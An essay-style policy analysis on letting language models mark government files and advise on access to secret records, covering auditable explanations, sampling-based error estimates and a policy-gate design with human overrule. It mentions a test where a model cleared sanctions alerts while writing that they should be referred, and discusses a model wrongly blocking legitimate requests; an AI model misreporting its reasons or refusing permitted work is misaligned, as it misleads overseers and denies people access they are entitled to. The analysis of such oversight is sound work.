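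Accountability also depends on explanation. Francis distrusts reasons that a model gives after the fact, but officials may also explain their decisions later. Under the regulation copied in CustomsMobile's *Classification standards*, an official doesn't have to describe the expected damage in writing when classifying something, but must be able to support the decision in writing if asked. If that is acceptable for officials, a model's stated reason could also let a reviewer check whether the facts and the rule justify the result.

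A model's stated reason can't by itself establish why the model decided as it did. In the sanctions test, one model cleared alerts while writing that they should be referred. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible explanation composed afterwards may not meet that requirement.

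An auditor can test the reason given for a model's decision, which isn't possible with an official's. If the stated reason for refusing a nurse access is that she has no relationship with the patient, the auditor can add the relationship, change nothing else and run the request again several times. If access is still refused, the stated reason wasn't the whole reason. This test is unnecessary for a policy gate, which returns the rule that produced each decision. In the hybrid design, therefore, only the label needs a justification, which a reviewer can compare with the document.

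### Labelling routine office files

A government personnel office probably has the authority to let a language model apply "controlled" markings to its unclassified files, if the model runs on an approved system. The guidance ISOO (2026) reissued in September makes the agency responsible for marking files accurately in every format, but does not explicitly require a person to apply each mark. The agency must also name a senior official and a programme manager in writing, handle challenges to its markings and inspect itself at least once a year.

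Measurement is also practical here because sensitive files are common. The office would need to read about 1,500 randomly chosen files to find 299 sensitive ones, which would take about 70 hours. If the model misses none of the 299, at most about 80 of the 8,000 sensitive files should end up unmarked. Those files would still be inside the office, where someone can correct their markings.

The model could then add markings by itself but send any proposal to remove one to a person. A clerk could check 100 random files a month in about five hours. Over a year she would see around 240 sensitive files, and if the model had marked them all, the office could be confident that the model was missing no more than about 1.2% of sensitive files. When an employee successfully challenges a marking, ISOO's guidance requires the office to correct the disputed file and tell everyone who holds it. The office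 should do the same for similar files.

Unnecessary markings would be the more likely failure, because a model that can only add restrictions will gradually make files harder to share. The same monthly sample would reveal these markings. A person should still review anything before it leaves the office, because a mistake is much harder to reverse afterward.

### Ruling on access to secret records

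Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks for a file on a weapons programme. A policy gate can confirm her clearance and her non-disclosure agreement. The remaining question is whether she needs the file for her work.

Measurement is a more immediate obstacle here than the law. If the agency gets 50,000 requests a year and should refuse 1% of them, it has 500 forbidden requests a year to test a model on. To show with 95% confidence that the model wrongly grants fewer than 0.1% of such requests, the agency would need to test it on 2,995 of them without an error. Collecting that many would take six years, and few models stay in service that long. Even then, the test would mainly cover honest people who asked for the wrong file, while the agency's greatest fear is a cleared employee who lies convincingly.

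It would be safer for the gate to refuse access unless the analyst's name is on the programme's list, and for a named official to decide who goes on it. The model would see her request and current assignments but not the secret file. It could summarise the case for the official and flag anything odd, such as a request unrelated to her project. It might also be allowed to delay an approval, but never to grant one, so that deceiving the model wouldn't be enough to open the file.

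Delaying approvals harms more than the analyst. The executive order directs agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, and a model that blocked one legitimate request in ten would stop thousands a year. An official on duty must therefore be able to overrule the model within hours, and the agency should count how often that happens.
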